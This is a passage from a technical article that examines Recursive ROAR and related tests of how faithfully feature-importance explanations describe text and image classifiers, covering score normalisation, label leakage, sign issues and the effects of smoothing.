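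If this happens across a dataset, performance falls below its fully masked level, where the classifier is guessing. RACU treats that level as the lowest possible, so the score can exceed 100%. Madsen, Reddy and Chandar therefore also report the area between the curves without the division. On RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another, the top score is 399.7%, because random masking already removes most of the performance and leaves a small number to divide by. The undivided area on RTE is 51.3 points, less than the 56.4 points for the top measure on SST2, even though that measure's RACU is only 187.3%.

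The paper's scores suggest that the division can fail for absolute measures too, although Madsen, Reddy and Chandar consider it sound in that case. With ten steps, a curve that never goes below the fully masked level can score at most about 95%, even with the most favourable random baseline. Several absolute measures score higher on bAbI-2 and bAbI-3, so performance must have fallen below the fully masked level, which was supposed to be the minimum. Small differences near the top of the scale on these tasks therefore mean little.

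### Does dependence on the task disappear?

The new experiment added two measures that work by masking tokens. Leave-one-out masks each token in turn and records how much the score for the label falls. Beam search looks for the masking order that does the most damage, extending the ten best partial orders by one token at a time. It took almost 21 hours on bAbI-2 with RoBERTa-base, compared with two minutes for the gradient, and was not feasible on the four datasets with the longest texts.

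In his thesis, Madsen concludes that faithfulness depends on the task and the model by default, but not after masked fine-tuning. He attributes this to a more robust model, a more correct test, or probably both.

The full results support part of this conclusion. On each of the 16 datasets, either signed leave-one-out or beam search scores highest, with both RoBERTa-base and the larger RoBERTa, so choosing between these two measures for such a model carries little risk. Beam search succeeds partly because it searches directly for the damage that the test measures. Leave-one-out does no such search, but it still comes first on seven datasets with RoBERTa-base, including the four where beam search was not feasible.

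But Recursive ROAR was never applied to either of these measures. Their consistency may come from the masked fine-tuning or from the measures themselves, and the two experiments cannot distinguish these explanations. For the measures that appear in both experiments, the order still changes with the task:

| Dataset | Gradient | Integrated gradients (absolute) | Input × gradient (signed) |
|---|---|---|---|
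| SST2 | 40.4 | 45.3 | −12.2 |
| IMDB | 47.8 | 35.4 | −6.2 |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 43.4 | 29.8 | −8.3 |
| bAbI-3 | 97.3 | 100.9 | 96.7 |

Signed input times gradient has a negative average on eight of the 16 datasets but scores 96.7% on bAbI-3, so its faithfulness still depends on the task. Whether the gradient or integrated gradients ranks higher also varies by dataset, and some of their rankings differ from those in Recursive ROAR. Integrated gradients ranked first on IMDB with retraining but ranks below the gradient without it. On the bAbI tasks, it ranked last with retraining but scores slightly higher than the gradient without it. The gradient beats absolute input times gradient more consistently, on 15 of the 16 datasets.

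All the absolute measures beat random masking on every dataset after masked fine-tuning. This is a smaller change than it sounds, because the gradient already scored positively on all eight datasets with RoBERTa under Recursive ROAR. The earlier finding of task dependence was mostly about how faithful each measure was and which was most faithful, and both still vary by task.

The claim that faithfulness no longer depends on the model has even less support. The new experiment by Madsen, Reddy and Chandar used two sizes of RoBERTa, which share an architecture and pretraining method. It did not include a BiLSTM, although the sharpest contrasts in the original study were between RoBERTa and the BiLSTM.

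## What can make a Recursive ROAR score misleading?

A Recursive ROAR score can change for reasons other than faithfulness. The best documented is class leakage, in which the choice of tokens to mask reveals the gold label.

Masking can reveal the gold label to the retrained classifier. Madsen and colleagues give the example of the word "and" in film reviews, which might be slightly more common in positive reviews. A measure that explains the gold label may then rank "and" highly in positive reviews but not in negative ones. If the researcher masks it only in the positive reviews, every "and" that remains marks a negative review, and the retrained classifier can learn this.

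In an invented example, 60 of 100 positive reviews contain "and", as do 40 of 100 negative reviews. A classifier that guesses "positive" when it finds this word and "negative" otherwise gets 120 of the 200 reviews right, or 60%. After masking, "and" remains only in the 40 negative reviews. A retrained classifier can call those 40 negative and all the others positive, which gets 140 right and raises accuracy to 70%, even though the texts contain fewer words.

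Recursion can partly fix this problem. The new classifier treats "and" as evidence for a negative review, so a faithful measure now ranks it highly in those 40 reviews, and the next round masks it there too. But this assumes the measure is faithful, which is what the test is meant to check. Madsen and colleagues add that masking 10% of the tokens at once can create new clues of the same kind.

In the Recursive ROAR paper, RoBERTa's performance on bAbI-3 rises slightly at a masking ratio of 60%. With integrated gradients and one token masked at a time, performance on the same task rose after two tokens. The paper attributes both rises to leakage and calls it encouraging that the problem appears mostly on the artificial bAbI tasks. However, a curve rises only if leakage outweighs the loss of the masked words. Weaker leakage slows the fall, and a less faithful measure would have the same effect.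 Even when the curve does rise, the RACU score alone doesn't show it.

### What the masks reveal

*Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that an explanation of the true label can select features that predict the label better than the complete input does. In its example, a patient whose discharge note records "denies chest pain" has a 55% chance of returning to hospital. Leaving out "denies" could make the chance look like 80%. The paper also proves that a measure that never uses the true label cannot have this effect on average.

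Explaining the model's own prediction would therefore stop masked texts from being more informative than complete ones. But it would bring back the problem with wrong predictions that led Madsen and colleagues to use the gold label. Some leakage would also remain, because the mask positions can still reveal the original model's prediction.

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, describe this second kind of leakage with mutual information, written $I$, which is the amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a masked input $\mathbf{x}'$, a label $y$ and a pattern of masked positions $M$,

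$$I(\mathbf{x}';y) = I(y;\mathbf{x}' \mid M) + I(y;M) - I(y;M \mid \mathbf{x}').$$

The left side is the information about the label in the masked input, which limits how well a retrained classifier can do. The terms on the right are:

- **Feature information:** what the remaining words tell us about the label once we know which positions are masked. This is what the test should measure.
- **Mask information:** what the pattern of masked positions tells us about the label by itself.
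- **Mitigator:** what the pattern would add for someone who already has the masked input. The harder the pattern is to see in the input, the more this term can offset the mask information.

The worst case is a replacement value that shows exactly which tokens were removed. The [MASK] token does this because it never appears in an ordinary review. The masked text therefore already contains the full pattern of removed tokens, so the mitigator is zero and the mask information counts in full.

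Rong and colleagues trained a network on only the masks to see how much their patterns can reveal about an image's class. The network reached almost 80% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images. They then replaced missing pixels with a slightly noisy weighted average of their neighbours, which makes the masks harder to detect. This change moved the version of integrated gradients that averages over noisy copies of the image from worst to best among the four versions compared.

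The new filling method also made the rankings of eight measures with and without retraining largely agree, raising their rank correlation from 0.15 to 0.84. Rong and colleagues therefore dropped retraining and called the resulting test ROAD, for Remove and Debias. Their filling method does not transfer directly to text, because two neighbouring words have no average. A language model could fill the gaps, but the words it predicts might introduce new evidence about the label.

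There is some evidence from text that the choice of words can reveal the label. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes explanations built to encode the model's prediction by choosing tokens statistically associated with it. With only ten tokens, these explanations reached 83.7% accuracy on the Movies dataset. The experiment kept the chosen tokens instead of masking them, so it doesn't show how much ordinary importance measures leak the label in Recursive ROAR.

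### Can leakage only lower a score?

Madsen and colleagues reply that leakage can make a measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. The formula above supports this for a given set of masked texts. Mask information is never negative, so with [MASK] it can only help the retrained classifier, and better performance means a lower RACU. Random masking gives no such help because it ignores the label. The argument is weaker over several rounds because each new explanation comes from a classifier that may have learned the leaked clue, and learning it changes which tokens the next round masks.

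Even if the reply holds, it applies only to individual scores, not to comparisons between them. Suppose two measures would score 40% and 35% without leakage, and leakage lowers the first score by 10 points and the second by 2. The scores become 30% and 33%, so the less faithful measure gets the higher score. This is an inference, because Madsen and colleagues do not report how much each measure leaks.

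There is reason to expect that some measures leak more than others in these experiments. Attention weights are computed without reference to a class, so they don't depend on a test text's gold label, while the other three measures all use the score for that label. With attention, the positions of the masks can still leak the model's own prediction. Attention may therefore have ranked first on five of the eight datasets partly because it leaks less, but nobody can tell from the published scores how much this contributed.

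### Leftover evidence for another class

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason why so many measures did worse than chance in ROAR. It attributes the result to the test's assumption that a good explanation identifies every feature useful for the task. An explanation should identify what the model used, and a trained model may ignore much of the useful information in the data, which a new model can then find during retraining.

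Redundancy is one source of such leftover information, and recursion was designed to deal with it. Cai and colleagues focus on another, which they call the sign issue. In the positive example "The plot is dull but the acting is great", a signed measure ranks "dull" last, but in negative reviews it ranks "dull" near the top. As in the "and" example, the word then survives masking mostly in positive reviews, where a retrained classifier can use it as evidence of a positive label.

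Without retraining, leaving "dull" in the text has the opposite effect and can raise the score above 100%. Signed measures can therefore look worse with retraining and better without it, for reasons mostly unrelated to how accurately they describe the model.

Cai and colleagues propose ranking features by the absolute value of their scores. They also propose keeping the highest-ranked features, removing the rest and retraining. A better explanation should then give higher accuracy. The table shows their results for integrated gradients on three image datasets. Every network was retrained with 10% of the pixels.

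| Dataset | Random pixels kept | Lowest-ranked pixels kept (as in ROAR) | Highest-ranked pixels kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 78.6% | 97.0% | 99.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 63.3% | 79.5% | 83.9% |
| STL-10 (photographs) | 60.2% | 60.7% | 72.0% |

By ROAR's standard, integrated gradients does worse than random selection on MNIST and CIFAR-10 and about as well on STL-10. When the network keeps the highest-ranked pixels, it beats random selection on all three. It also averages higher than plain gradients and SmoothGrad, though its 0.4-point lead over SmoothGrad on CIFAR-10 is within the variation between runs.

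These results support the new test less than they seem to. Cai and colleagues expected integrated gradients to win because of its theory, and they count the agreement in the new test's favour, but an evaluation should check whether the theory holds in practice. Leakage is also more dangerous in a test that keeps features, because it raises accuracy, which this kind of test counts as success. The first theorem of Jethani and colleagues is about this situation.

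The other remedy gave mixed results. Cai and colleagues removed the 90% of pixels with the largest absolute scores and retrained only the network's final layer. Integrated gradients clearly beat random removal on MNIST (11.4% accuracy against 32.9%, where lower is better), but not on CIFAR-10 (19.7% against 19.1%). The earlier ROAR results also suggest that signs are only part of the problem, because squaring the scores without adding noise left the basic methods barely above chance.

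The experiments by Cai and colleagues used only images, but the sign issue could also affect text. It does not affect attention weights or the gradient's $L_2$ norm, which are never negative, but the formulas for input times gradient and integrated gradients keep the sign. If Madsen and colleagues ranked tokens by these signed values, the issue could help explain why these two measures scored below zero on SNLI with the BiLSTM while attention and the plain gradient scored above zero. It cannot be the whole explanation, because both measures scored well on SNLI with RoBERTa. Recursion should also reduce the problem, since "dull" becomes evidence for the positive label after the first round and a faithful measure would then rank it highly.

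### Better scores from blurred explanations

The problems so far mostly make good measures look bad. Song, Cha and Seo (2026), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, show that an explanation can also get a better ROAR score without containing any more information about the model. They took the importance scores for an image and blurred them, using only the scores themselves. Let $Z$ stand for the model and the method of explanation, $X$ for the image, $A$ for the original scores and $\tilde{A}$ for the blurred ones. Then

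$$I(Z;\tilde{A} \mid X) \le I(Z;A \mid X).$$

This follows from the data processing inequality, the theorem that processing a signal cannot add information about its source, so blurring can only lose information about the model.

Song and colleagues made 81 comparisons, covering three image datasets, nine sets of scores and three removal rates. A Gaussian blur improved the average ROAR result in 76 of them. Max-pooling, which replaces each score with the highest one nearby, improved it in 74. ROAD didn't solve the problem, since blurring improved its result in 78 comparisons and max-pooling in 76.

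A small counterexample shows how this is possible. An input has two features, $X_1$ and $X_2$, each set by a separate fair coin toss, and the label is $X_1$. The explanation gives a score of 2 to the feature that the model supposedly relies on and 1 to the other. The higher-scored feature is $X_1$ half the time and $X_2$ the other half. Removing it therefore leaves $X_1$, and so the label, in the input in half of the cases.

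Suppose we replace each of the two scores with their sum, which is always 3, and subtract a tiny amount from the second. The resulting scores are the same for every model, so they contain no information about which feature the model relies on. But they always rank $X_1$ first, and removing $X_1$ destroys all information about the label, so they get the best possible ROAR score.

The example is artificial, because a properly trained classifier would have no reason to rely on $X_2$. But it shows that ROAR gives higher scores to explanations that identify information in the data, whether or not they derive it from the model.

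On real images, the likely reason is that neighbouring pixels are redundant. Song and colleagues erased half of each image in CUB-200, a collection of bird photographs. Accuracy after retraining was 71.0% when they erased scattered random pixels and 28.2% when they erased one random rectangle, although neither choice uses the model. Blurring makes the removed areas more like rectangles. Across the unblurred measures, a linear fit on the smoothness of the scores accounted for 82% to 95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the removal rate. This fits the earlier observation that the two successful methods in ROAR tended to remove whole objects.

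Song and colleagues leave the question open for text. RoBERTa can often predict one missing word from the words around it, so masking a whole phrase may remove more information than masking the same number of scattered words. If so, measures that spread importance over neighbouring words would have an advantage over the usual random baseline, which masks scattered tokens. The effect could be smaller than in images, because adjacent words repeat each other less than adjacent pixels do. An equivalent test for text would average each token's importance with that of its neighbours, then run Recursive ROAR on the original and the smoothed scores. It would also need a second random baseline that masks runs of adjacent tokens.

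### The retrained models are not the deployed model

A company cannot use Recursive ROAR to determine directly whether it can trust the explanations of a review classifier it already uses. After the first round, the test uses explanations of newly trained classifiers, which may rely on different words. Madsen and colleagues accept that the score describes an architecture trained on a particular dataset rather than one specific model.

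The confidence intervals describe uncertainty about an average over five seeds. Individual models usually vary more than their average does, so the paper is optimistic in suggesting that the intervals indicate what to expect from an individual model. The company's classifier could have unfaithful explanations even if the average score for its architecture is high.

Madsen, Reddy and Chandar later listed this substitution among their reasons for abandoning retraining, along with the computation it requires and the leakage of the gold label. Masked fine-tuning avoids the substitution, but only for a model trained that way from the start. Cai and colleagues freeze most of the explained network and retrain only its final layer, on 10% of the training data. This keeps the tested model closer to the original than full retraining does, and they estimate that it takes about 100 times less computation.

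There are still good reasons to retrain. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, the 2026 taxonomy, calls ROAR "one of the more defensible faithfulness criteria" because it explicitly controls for distribution shift, the difference between altered inputs and those the model was trained on. The drawback it names is the computation retraining requires. Without retraining, an ordinary classifier that has never learned to handle masked text may make errors because of the masks themselves. The taxonomy also advises against treating any single metric as authoritative, because a method that ranks first on one metric often ranks last on another. Song and colleagues don't recommend giving up ROAR either, but they want researchers to report how smooth the importance scores are alongside the results.

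### Comparing scores across models and datasets

RACU divides by the area between the random baseline and the fully masked performance. If a classifier can still predict the label with every token masked, perhaps from the length of the text, that area is close to zero. Then none of the tokens really matter, and Madsen and colleagues expect erratic scores with wide confidence intervals.

With three masking ratios, if the random baseline falls from 90 to 70 to 50, lowering the measure's middle point by one adds 2.5 percentage points to RACU. If the baseline only falls from 90 to 89 to 88, the same change adds 50 points. SNLI is a milder real example, since full masking lowers the BiLSTM's performance much less there than on IMDB. The interval for integrated gradients is about ±5 points on SNLI and ±1 on IMDB, even though the BiLSTM's performance on complete texts varies slightly less on SNLI.

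A large area does not make scores comparable either. Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2025), in *Normalized AOPC*, studied a common score that masks tokens in order of importance and averages the fall in the model's output, without retraining. AOPC stands for area over the perturbation curve. They give an example of two linear models with four features each, where every feature is present and the correct explanation is known:

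| Model | Feature weights | Average fall with the correct ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1, 0.4 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.0, 0.1, 0.7, 0.2 | 0.90 |

Both explanations are perfect, but the second model gets a higher score because it relies mostly on one feature. Real text classifiers differ in the same way. On short Yelp reviews, the best attainable score averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be close to the maximum for the first model but far below it for the second.

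Edin and colleagues search for the masking orders that give each model its lowest and highest scores on each text, then rescale the actual score to that range. Rescaling often changed which model appeared to have the most faithful explanations, but rarely changed the ranking of the measures within one model. They recommend rescaling even when comparing two models with the same architecture trained from different seeds.

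RACU's normalisation adjusts for differences between tasks, but solves only part of this problem. Its upper limit assumes that performance could drop to the fully masked level immediately, and even a perfect ranking may not achieve that if a model can use evidence spread over many words. Finding the real limit for each model would require retraining for every masking order in the search, which would take far too much computation.

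So although integrated gradients scored a RACU of 38% for the BiLSTM and 33% for RoBERTa on SST, the BiLSTM's explanations are not necessarily more faithful. The reversal on SNLI is stronger evidence, because different upper limits cannot change the order of measures within one model, although unequal leakage could.
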